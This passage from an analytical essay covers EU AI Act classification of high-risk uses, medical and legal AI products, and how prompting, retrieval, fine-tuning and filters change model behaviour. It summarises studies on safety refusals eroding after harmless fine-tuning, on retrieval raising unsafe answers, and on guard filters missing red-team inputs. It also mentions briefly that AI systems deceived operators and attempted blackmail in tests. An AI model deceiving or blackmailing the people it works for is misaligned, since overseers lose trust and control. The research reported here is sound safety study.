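The employer gets the least help in the third row. Its provider has excluded high-risk uses, as the Commission wants, and so owes the employer no documents. That is fair if the employer read the exclusion and ignored it, but harder on a school whose staff started using the assistant without telling anyone. The duty to help will mostly apply to providers of narrow products who never thought about high-risk uses and may have little useful documentation to hand over.

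A company that builds a screener on somebody else's model is in a better position than an employer that improvises one. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### The draft guidelines and the new deadlines

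The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Each provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise that decision. Businesses had until 23 July 2026 to propose changes to the draft, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so paragraph 12 may still change.

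Providers also have more time than the original Act allowed. The July regulation moved both of the main deadlines for high-risk systems.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

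The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules only when standards and guidance were available. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. It adds that the EU's AI Office is preparing further guidelines on Article 25 and on which changes to a system count as substantial.

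A company that lawfully sells a job-application screener before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it is harder to apply when the supplier replaces a screener's underlying model every few months, because somebody has to decide whether each new model is a significant design change.

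From the same date in December 2027, certain deployers will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start to use it, and update the assessment if the relevant facts change. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until January 2027. The assessment should capture some of the context that a provider cannot know.

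### Two health assistants

A seller can promote a health product for uses close to a sensitive purpose while disclaiming that purpose. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a part of its chat assistant where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI promoted it for understanding test results and preparing for appointments, but said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, also prohibited tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

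Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in the same month. It included tools for hospitals and insurers, and let some American subscribers connect their health records so that Claude could summarise their medical history and explain test results in plain language. Anthropic's usage policy at that time treated healthcare as a high-risk area. Organisations that used Claude to give consumers medical advice had to have a qualified professional review the advice first and disclose that they were using AI.

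| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted use | Understanding test results, preparing for appointments | Summarising medical history, explaining test results |
| Stated limit | Not for diagnosis or treatment | Claude refers users to health professionals for personal guidance |
| Rule in the usage policy | No tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | Professional review when an organisation gives consumers medical advice |

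Neither company plainly contradicts itself, because explaining a result is different from making a diagnosis. If a kidney test result is below the normal range, the assistant can explain what the test measures and what the range is. But the user will probably then ask whether they have kidney disease, and a useful answer based on their own records is very close to tailored medical advice. Whether the assistant stays within the stated limit depends on how it handles that second question, which readers can't learn from the announcement or the policy.

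The usage policies also have a limited role here because they mainly govern what customers may do with the product. A clinic that breaks the rule on professional review may lose its account. Someone alone at home with a blood test has no professional to involve, so a rule written for clinics does little to help them.

ChatGPT Health was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom at launch. In Europe, a central question for such a product would be whether its intended purpose made it a medical device. If it did, and if the product needed an independent assessment, it would also be high-risk under the AI Act. Under the Commission's approach to broad marketing, the examples in the advertisements would then matter much more than a single sentence about diagnosis.

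### Intended use in American medical law

American law has a similar test. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, determines this "intended use" from objective evidence, including labels, advertisements, statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Neither the company's private intention nor a disclaimer settles the matter.

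Under a 2021 amendment, the FDA will not infer a new intended use solely because a company knows that health professionals are using its approved or cleared device in that way. In the Commission's draft, by contrast, a foreseeable high-risk use can count against a provider that advertises its system broadly and sets no consistent limits. The FDA's rule is more lenient toward companies whose customers find new uses for their products, partly because doctors have long been free to use medical products in ways the label doesn't mention.

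In 2016, Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a professional's recommendations and let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The legal test therefore includes part of the deployment context. A program that shows a doctor the basis for its recommendations might qualify, but it would not qualify under this exclusion if it gave its recommendations to patients.

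The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. The earlier version favoured software that gave doctors a list of options over software that gave one answer. The new version allows a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This makes sense, since adding inappropriate options would not make the doctor's decision safer. It also means more depends on whether the doctor can check the recommendation.

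The agency revised its guidance on wellness products at the same time. In July 2025, it had warned Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood pressure estimation feature was a medical device, although the company presented it as a wellness feature. The FDA reasoned that blood pressure is closely tied to the diagnosis of hypertension. Under the revised guidance, some wearables that estimate blood pressure can count as wellness products if the seller makes no medical claims and meets other conditions. A change in marketing or in the regulator's policy can thus move a sensor from one legal category to another without affecting the accuracy of its readings.

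### Whisper in hospitals

A product can be sold for a purpose that the developer of its underlying model warned against. OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in 2022, and anyone can download it and build on it. In the model card, OpenAI warned that transcripts may include text that nobody spoke, and recommended against using Whisper in high-risk domains such as decision-making, where errors could seriously affect outcomes. The licence did not prohibit such uses.

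The French company Nabla used Whisper to build a tool that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients and drafts notes from them. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using the tool, and that it had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language. The product's intended purpose was clear, and it was close to what OpenAI had recommended against.

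Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured the problem in a 2024 paper, *Careless Whisper*, by comparing Whisper's transcripts of thousands of short recordings with what people had said. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people. In one case, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Invented passages were more common in recordings with long pauses, which often occur in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke.

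The 1% rate applies to short recordings, and a medical visit is much longer. Suppose a visit consists of 50 such segments, each with an independent 1% chance of containing invented text. The chance that the whole transcript contains none is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%, so about 39% of visits would have at least one invention. This calculation is only an illustration, since errors may cluster in certain visits. Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper itself, without Nabla's adaptations or a doctor's review, so neither the 1% nor the 39% is an estimate for Nabla's product.

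A better estimate would require comparing Nabla's notes with recordings of real visits. The Associated Press reported that Nabla deleted the original audio for what the company called data safety reasons. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy, but a doctor who doubts a sentence in a note can't check it against the recording and has to rely on memory, perhaps after seeing twenty patients that day.

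After the report, Nabla acknowledged that Whisper could invent text, said it was working on the problem, and pointed out that doctors had to edit and approve the notes. OpenAI said it was trying to reduce such errors and referred to its usage policies and its advice against high-risk uses. Both answers are reasonable, but OpenAI's warning could not show whether Nabla's additions had solved the problem, and requiring doctors to approve each note does not show how much invented text they catch.

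The new European rules on suppliers might not have helped much either. Whisper only transcribes and translates speech, so it would probably not count as a general-purpose model. If Nabla's tool were a high-risk system, OpenAI could then probably rely on the exemption for open-source components and would not need a written agreement with Nabla. The company that chose the medical purpose would bear most of the responsibility, which seems right, but it would also have to do most of the work of finding out how the model fails.

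### A claim about invented text in Texas

American authorities can also act against a false claim without deciding whether a product is a medical device. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had given the company their patients' data. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000.

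The attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor check them. It also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

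If a tester checks n summaries and finds no severe errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To support the advertised rate of less than one in 100,000, the company would therefore have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, each checked by someone able to recognise one. It would also have needed to define "severe", because a missing dose might be severe for a patient going home alone but minor for one whose nurse checks the chart.

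Pieces got into trouble partly because its claim was precise. A competitor that called its summaries "safe and reliable" would have told hospitals less and given investigators less to check. Laws against misleading claims can therefore encourage sellers to be vague, unless buyers insist on figures or regulators require them. The settlement addressed this only for Pieces, by requiring it to explain the figures it chose to publish.

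### Rules for uses or rules for models?

Setting requirements by intended purpose works best if harm comes mainly from using a system in a sensitive setting. The Commission took this view in 2020, when it proposed to identify high-risk AI by sector and intended use. The advantages are that a company selling a song-recognition app does not have to meet standards designed for courts, and that testers can work out which people and errors matter.

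Boine and Rolnick argue that judging risk by intended purpose misses harms from systems that are not sold for a high-risk use. For example, lawyers filed briefs citing court cases that a language model had invented, although the model was not making a legal decision. ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement. A companion chatbot encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen of England.

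Their most difficult example for a use-based law is a drug-discovery model, not a general-purpose product. The model had a narrow and respectable purpose, but when researchers changed its aim to look for toxic molecules, it proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons. A regulator who examined only the original purpose would have checked only whether the model found good drugs.

These examples support some rules that apply to a model whatever the product, such as the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, but they do not show that such rules could replace rules on uses. Testing a model before release could show that it can design toxic molecules, but not whether it ranks accountants fairly in Lyon. The invented court cases could support either approach, since a developer could make the model invent fewer cases and a law firm could check the citations.

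The July 2026 regulation combines the two approaches in a new prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system if generating such images is its intended purpose. Unless there are reasonable and adequate safeguards, a provider also may not sell a system whose design, training or capabilities make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A provider that advertises an image generator for holiday cards could therefore break the law if the system can easily produce such images and lacks those safeguards. A deployer violates the prohibition only by using a system for the purpose of producing such images.

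The regulation similarly counts part of a product as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent risks to health or safety, or if its failure would endanger people. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling the software that controls a machine's brakes a convenience feature.

In both cases, lawmakers could name the harm in advance, either as a type of image that is almost always wrong to make or as an injury that would follow from a failure. Such a rule is much harder to write for a system that ranks people, because a ranking of job applicants can be lawful and useful. That a chat assistant could foreseeably produce one is no reason to ban it.

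## Adapting a general-purpose model to one use

Engineers adapt a general-purpose model to one use with instructions, retrieved documents, further training, tools or filters. Until they do, the model behaves as before, even if the company changes the product's intended purpose in its brochure. The methods change different parts of the system, and some can weaken safeguards that the model's developer tested before release.

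### Five ways to adapt a model

Suppose a housing association wants an assistant to handle tenants' repair requests. It pays a provider for access to a general-purpose language model, and its software team uses the model to build the assistant.

The team would probably begin by writing a system prompt, a text that the software puts before every conversation. In it, they might tell the model to discuss only repairs and to give the emergency number to anyone who smells gas. The model computes its reply from the prompt and the tenant's message together. Its parameters stay the same, so the team can revise the prompt in an afternoon. But instructions only make some replies more likely than others, and a tenant's message may lead the model to depart from them.

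Good instructions can improve a model's work considerably. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that a prompting method called Medprompt brought GPT-4 to 90.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, Medprompt chooses worked examples to suit each question, has the model write out its reasoning, repeats the question with the choices in different orders, and combines the answers.

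Retrieval searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. When a tenant asks who pays for a broken window, the model receives the question along with the most relevant passages from the tenancy handbook. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the answer as G(i, q) without retrieval and G(i, D, q) with it, where G is the model, i the instructions, q the question and D the set of retrieved passages. The model keeps everything it learned in training, so it can mix the handbook's rules with rules from elsewhere.

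In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare retrieval to an open-book exam. A model recalling the year of an obscure court case from memory may produce a plausible, incorrect year, but it can copy the correct one if the case record is in its prompt. The search can still return the wrong passage, because the one worded most like the query may come from another jurisdiction or state a rule that no longer applies.

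Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the parameters. The team collects examples that pair a tenant's message x with the reply y it wants, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss:

L = −(average of log π(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives the desired reply. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the loss on the example falls from about 2.3 to 0.2. The formula depends only on the team's examples, so if they include no dangerous requests, it does not reward the model for continuing to refuse such requests.

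A connected tool lets the model's output trigger an action, such as booking a plumber. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. Connecting a tool doesn't change the model's parameters, but it means a mistake can send a plumber to the wrong flat. The association can limit the damage by making the tool accept only a trade, a date and the address already on the tenant's account.

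A filter is a separate program, often another language model, that checks incoming messages or outgoing replies and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Engineers usually treat it as one of several layers of protection.

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves untouched | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text in front of every request | The model's parameters and abilities | The builder, though the provider may add its own |
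| Retrieval | The information in the prompt | The parameters, including whatever else the model has learned | Whoever chooses the documents and the search program |
| Further training | The parameters | Usually most of the model's other abilities | Anyone who has the parameters, or a customer if the provider offers training as a service |
| Tools | What the output can do | The parameters | The builder and the deployer, who grant access |
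| Filters | Which messages and replies get through | The main model | The provider for default filters, the builder for its own |

### Better at a task, or restricted to it

Making a model better at a task raises the share of that task's requests it handles correctly, while restricting the model limits what it can do in response to any request. Suppose the housing assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which 950 concern repairs. Further training raises its accuracy on repairs from 90% to 96%, so its mistakes fall from 95 to 38. The accuracy figure doesn't cover the other 50 messages. The assistant answered 20 of those before the training, including one about how to evict a lodger, and it may well answer 20 afterwards.

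Google made MedGemma by giving its Gemma 3 model further medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma performed only slightly worse than general models of the same size on tests of general ability. Its developers consider this an advantage because medical work often requires other skills. But this training would not work for a hospital that wanted a model that could only discuss medicine.

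Effective restriction usually comes from limiting a model's possible outputs. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a small classifier that sorts patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories. It outperformed a general language model and a medical one, both about 70 times its size, though the researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven because only the classifier had trained on the hospital's data. However accurate it is, a classifier can only choose a category, so it may send a patient to the wrong queue but can't recommend a dose.

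Instructions are a much weaker restriction. When An and colleagues told models to answer only from the retrieved documents, the models often added their own knowledge. The models gave unsafe answers at nearly the same rate whether the instructions prohibited or invited them to use that knowledge.

### Safeguards after further training

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but these safeguards can collapse after further training on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusals. Researchers check for this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an unsafe answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines why the collapse happens in models whose rate starts close to zero.

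*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits several groups, including Qi and colleagues in 2023, with finding that training a model on ordinary examples from standard instruction-following datasets can weaken its safeguards. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard without meaning to, even if its training data contains nothing objectionable.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why further training can make a model less safe. One is that safe behaviour occupies a basin in the space of possible parameter values, and training can push the parameters out of it if the best values for the new task differ from the best values for safety. Another is that new examples can override the developer's safety training when they resemble it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that refusals depend on a routing mechanism on the output side of the model, which harmless training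 disrupts. This would also explain why safety can be recovered.

Recovery may be incomplete, though. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that handles images and text picked up harmful behaviour from training on a narrow dataset. In one test, it described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and an AI judge gave it a misalignment score of 95. After additional training on harmless data, its description was judgmental and stereotyped, and the score was 55. This is only one example, and it is evidence about repair, not about whether harmless data can cause damage.

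A provider's published refusal rate applies only to the model parameters it tested. If a housing association trains the model further on repair requests, those parameters change, and the association needs to repeat the safety tests. A lower refusal rate would hardly matter, though, if the model could only output one of twelve repair categories.

### Safeguards after retrieval

Retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the source is reputable. An and colleagues, working with the financial information company Bloomberg, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 language models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. An AI judge classified the answers. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them, and the number of risk categories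 in which it was unsafe rose from seven to all 16 in the test.

Unsafe paragraphs explain only a small part of this increase. All five paragraphs were safe in 94.7% of cases, and in those cases Llama-3-8B still gave an unsafe answer 7.9% of the time. When at least one paragraph was unsafe, it did so 31.5% of the time. The overall rate was therefore about 9.2% (0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%), and more than four fifths of the unsafe answers came from cases where all five paragraphs were safe.

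In some of these cases, the model misused harmless information. For example, it used a document about countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech promoting denial. In others, it added harmful information from its own knowledge that it did not give without retrieval. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse direct questions but does not prepare them for summarising sources.

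*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) separated the possible causes by testing five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: without documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the answer. Documents on the same topic but without the answer made no lasting difference to three models, had a slight effect on Phi-4 and had a clear effect on Qwen-2.5. Random documents led to the safest behaviour, so a longer prompt is not enough to cause the problem.

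This follow-up weakens the claim that safe documents generally make models unsafe, since they clearly did so in only one of the five models. It also shows that the risk depends heavily on what the deployer's own files contain. Llama-3.1-8B accurately answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents and 41.3% when a document contained the answer. A chemical company whose manuals describe dangerous reactions is closer to the second condition than a housing association with a tenancy handbook.

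Adding retrieval changed models' safety rankings less than their rates of unsafe answers. An and colleagues found that the models that were safest alone were mostly the safest with retrieval too, but there were exceptions in both studies. Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval partly because it was bad at using documents, and it refused to answer 22% of harmless questions. Qwen-2.5 was third safest of five on its own but least safe when documents contained the answer or covered the topic. Testing a model alone can also overstate its risk, since An and colleagues found that attack prompts that worked without retrieval failed with it.

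Both studies used models that are now old or small, and even among these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers in only 0.7% of cases with safe paragraphs. An and colleagues also assumed that no product should answer any of their questions. That is reasonable for questions about malware, but their categories also include tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law. A tool for financial advisers may have to answer some questions that a public chatbot should refuse, and refuse others that the chatbot could safely answer.

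### What general filters miss in finance

*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists hazards of the second type. One example is the question "what is XYZ Capital asking about today?" There is no obvious reason for a general filter to block this question, but a product that serves several investment firms could reveal one client's plans to another by answering it. The list also includes using inside information, suggesting a trade that would manipulate a price, and telling a client whether to buy a share.

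The researchers, also at Bloomberg, included irrelevance as a hazard, so a product that gives relationship advice violates their specification. They also allowed for differences between products, since offensive language may be acceptable in a tool that quotes social media but not in a research assistant. One general safety standard allows specialised advice if the model adds a disclaimer, but a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for a broker whose recommendations must suit the client and have a reasonable basis.

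Gehrmann and colleagues tested four existing filters on 10,400 inputs from exercises in which people tried to make Bloomberg's financial products misbehave. Trained annotators had marked 5,898 of the inputs as unsafe. The researchers ran each filter with its default instructions and again with instructions that described the financial hazards. They measured false alarms on 649 ordinary business questions.

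| Filter | Unsafe inputs caught (default) | False alarms (default) | Unsafe inputs caught (finance instructions) | False alarms (finance instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0.0% | 35% | 32.8% |

Telling the filters about finance did not solve the problem. ShieldGemma then caught more than three times as many unsafe inputs, but it also blocked about a third of the ordinary questions, which would make the product unusable. Even a false alarm rate of 1% can be too high. If one question in 10,000 is malicious, a filter with that rate blocks about 100 ordinary questions for each malicious one.

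Developers had trained the filters for other hazards, so low scores on insider trading are no surprise. More worryingly, the filters also did poorly on violence, drugs and other subjects they were built to recognise. On a measure combining missed cases and false alarms, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.94 out of 1 in its developer's own test but 0.34 on these subjects in the financial data.

Bloomberg sells financial software and benefits if buyers believe that finance needs specialised safeguards. The filters are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow added instructions better. A question that a filter misses does not always cause harm, because the product may still answer it properly. But the results are strong enough to reject the assumption that a filter's published score applies to every product that uses it.

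### Legal research tools

If general safeguards fit special uses badly, products built for those uses might do better. Sellers of legal research tools made this claim after several lawyers filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content of Westlaw, its legal database.

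Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested these claims in spring 2024 with more than 200 legal questions, which they had registered publicly in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly said that a source supported a statement.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
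| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The specialised tools were an improvement on GPT-4, which had no legal database and hallucinated more often than any of them. But an answer can link to a real case and still be wrong about it. One Lexis+ AI answer described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it. One answer from the Westlaw tool included the claim that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a decision of the United States Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. LexisNexis's slogan might be true if it means only that the links lead to real documents, but a lawyer would expect it to mean more than that.

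Ask Practical Law AI also shows that restricting a tool to a narrower set of documents can make it less useful without making its answers more reliable. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers and often failed to give a full answer. Its hallucination rate across all questions matched that of Lexis+ AI, but it gave direct answers to only 38% of them. About 45% of those direct answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

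These products have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study did not cover Lexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Newer products have not eliminated errors. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in April 2026. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court in October reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Court cases cannot show how often such errors happen, because nobody counts the correct briefs.

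General models have not steadily improved at avoiding invented citations either. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen and Yin (2026) asked 21 models to supply case citations from memory, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100. Models with legal training did little better. This suggests that a legal product's main advantage is its database rather than its model's legal training.

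*VLAIR*, a comparison by the AI testing company Vals AI, supports this explanation. In July 2025, it tested three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, which could search the web, on 200 American legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on the quality of their sources, which made up 40% of the total score. All four products had total scores between 74% and 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

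Vals let companies withdraw their products before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals customer. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the study cannot show whether their 2024 tools improved. It does show that by mid-2025 a general assistant with web search could match some specialised legal products on accuracy. A lawyer who has to cite authority in court may still prefer the product with better sources.

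### General models and clinical tools

Training a model on medical text, as distinct from building a medical product, often improves that model. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that medical models did better on clinical reasoning than Llama 2 models of the same size. But *BRIDGE* (2025), which tested 95 models on 87 clinical tasks, found that most medical models did worse than general ones, partly because developers had built the medical models on outdated ones. For the same reason, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that medical training may still be useful even when a general model outperforms a medical one.

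The advantage of specialisation can therefore disappear when a better general model comes out and return when developers adapt a newer one. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a November study of 14 models on 3,076 medical questions, the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. A specialised model can also need less computation. The smallest MedGemma needed about 500 times less than the most computationally demanding model its developers compared it with.

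Two studies from June 2026 compared finished products and reached opposite conclusions. Both included OpenEvidence, a clinical reference tool that answers doctors' questions with citations. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the first, which Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published in *Nature Medicine*. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on exam questions, simulated medical conversations and 100 questions from real doctors. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports exam scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate.

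Peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the exam questions and answers in training. The questions from real doctors are better evidence than the exam, since a model is less likely to have memorised them. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results.

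Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that doctors preferred OpenEvidence to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to newer versions of GPT and Claude. Their main measure was the percentage of comparisons a tool won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's lead was not overwhelming, since doctors rated its answer more accurate than Claude's in 38% of direct comparisons and otherwise saw a tie or preferred Claude.

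| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the doctors' questions | An organisation's ChatGPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of questions | 100 | 620 |
| Graders | 12 doctors at one institution | 149 doctors in 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Score each answer separately | Choose between two answers |
| Preferred | General models | OpenEvidence |
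| Main doubt about independence | Alleged plan for a competing product | OpenEvidence ran the survey, and 1.2% of the doctors it emailed completed it |

Each kind of product did better on questions that doctors had typed into that kind of product. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors may use the two kinds for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If many doctors do the same, both results could be correct, and a hospital would need to know which kind of question its staff ask.

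The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the studies also disagreed on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations that both used. GPT outscored OpenEvidence on it by 88.0% to 62.6% in the first study, but doctors in the second rated OpenEvidence more accurate, by 14 points on the win-minus-loss measure. The first study used AI models as graders, which may favour answers like their own. But when Feng and colleagues tried AI graders on their own questions, the graders generally agreed with the doctors about which tool was best. The studies also used different versions of GPT and Claude and different scoring methods, so the cause of the disagreement remains unclear. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

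### Marcus's case for narrow systems

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the industry should stop using general-purpose models for everything. In *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential*, Marcus (2025) recommends narrow tools engineered for particular problems because they are "often more effective". He also argues that narrow tools are safer, in a New York Times essay quoted in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. Generative AI systems have deceived their operators and attempted blackmail in tests, but Marcus does not expect AlphaFold or Waymo's driverless cars to do anything similar, because they operate within far tighter limits.

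The evidence from law and medicine only partly supports the claim about effectiveness. Adaptation often helps, but general products have matched or beaten some specialised ones, and the result depends on the questions, the graders and the age of the underlying model. Marcus's own examples support the claim better, since a chat assistant cannot replace AlphaFold. But predicting protein shapes is much less like conversation than answering a lawyer's question is.

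His safety argument is right about AlphaFold. Its output is a set of positions for a protein's atoms, so it cannot produce a threat. The limited output protects people from blackmail here, and a narrow purpose does not guarantee such a limit. Many products with a narrow purpose contain a general language model that can write any text. The Bloomberg products in the filter study answered questions about finance, yet people who deliberately attacked them got 772 unsafe answers out of 7,340, or about one in ten.

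A system with limited outputs can still be dangerous. A driverless taxi can run someone over, and the drug-discovery model that proposed chemical weapons could output only molecules. Marcus's argument applies best to harms that require a wide range of actions, such as blackmail. It applies much less to harms from a system that does its one job badly or does it for someone who intends harm.

A high score doesn't show that a product stays within its purpose. Doctors may be right to prefer OpenEvidence's answers about drug safety, but their ratings don't show how it would handle a request unrelated to medicine. Feng and colleagues excluded such requests, which was appropriate for a study of clinical accuracy. To test for this, a tester has to send the product requests outside its purpose and check what the software allows it to do.

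The housing association could get much of the safety that Marcus wants from a general model by restricting it to choosing a trade and a date from two lists in the booking form. The model could still write a threatening letter, but the form would have no field for one. However, tenants would lose the chance to ask why their boiler keeps breaking down.

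## Operating limits and hazards: designing for one deployment

The housing association's booking form limits what its assistant can do. Engineers can also limit the conditions in which a system operates by setting its operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from automated driving, where the same car may be safe on a dry main road and dangerous on an icy one. Some safety engineers want to apply ODDs to products built on general-purpose models.

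### A driverless taxi's limits

California law defines an ODD as the domain in which an automated system "is designed to properly operate". The definition lists geographic area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day, and allows for other constraints. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain of the company's driverless taxis in California. In August 2026 it covered every type of road, every speed limit, every hour of the day and all rain and fog. It mainly excluded places outside a map and roads with widespread snow or ice.

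Waymo enforces these limits at several points. It validates its cars in a new area before running them there without drivers. During operation, it can restrict some or all cars at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather. If a car still meets conditions outside its limits, its software should bring it to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop in a safe place. The software also alerts any trained driver on board, who can take over. According to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, EU authorities approve a vehicle's weather limits as part of its ODD, and the vehicle must similarly perform a minimum risk manoeuvre when it reaches them.

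State regulators also have a role in setting the company's limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current domain in November 2025. Waymo then asked the state's Public Utilities Commission, in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), to approve an updated passenger safety plan for that domain.

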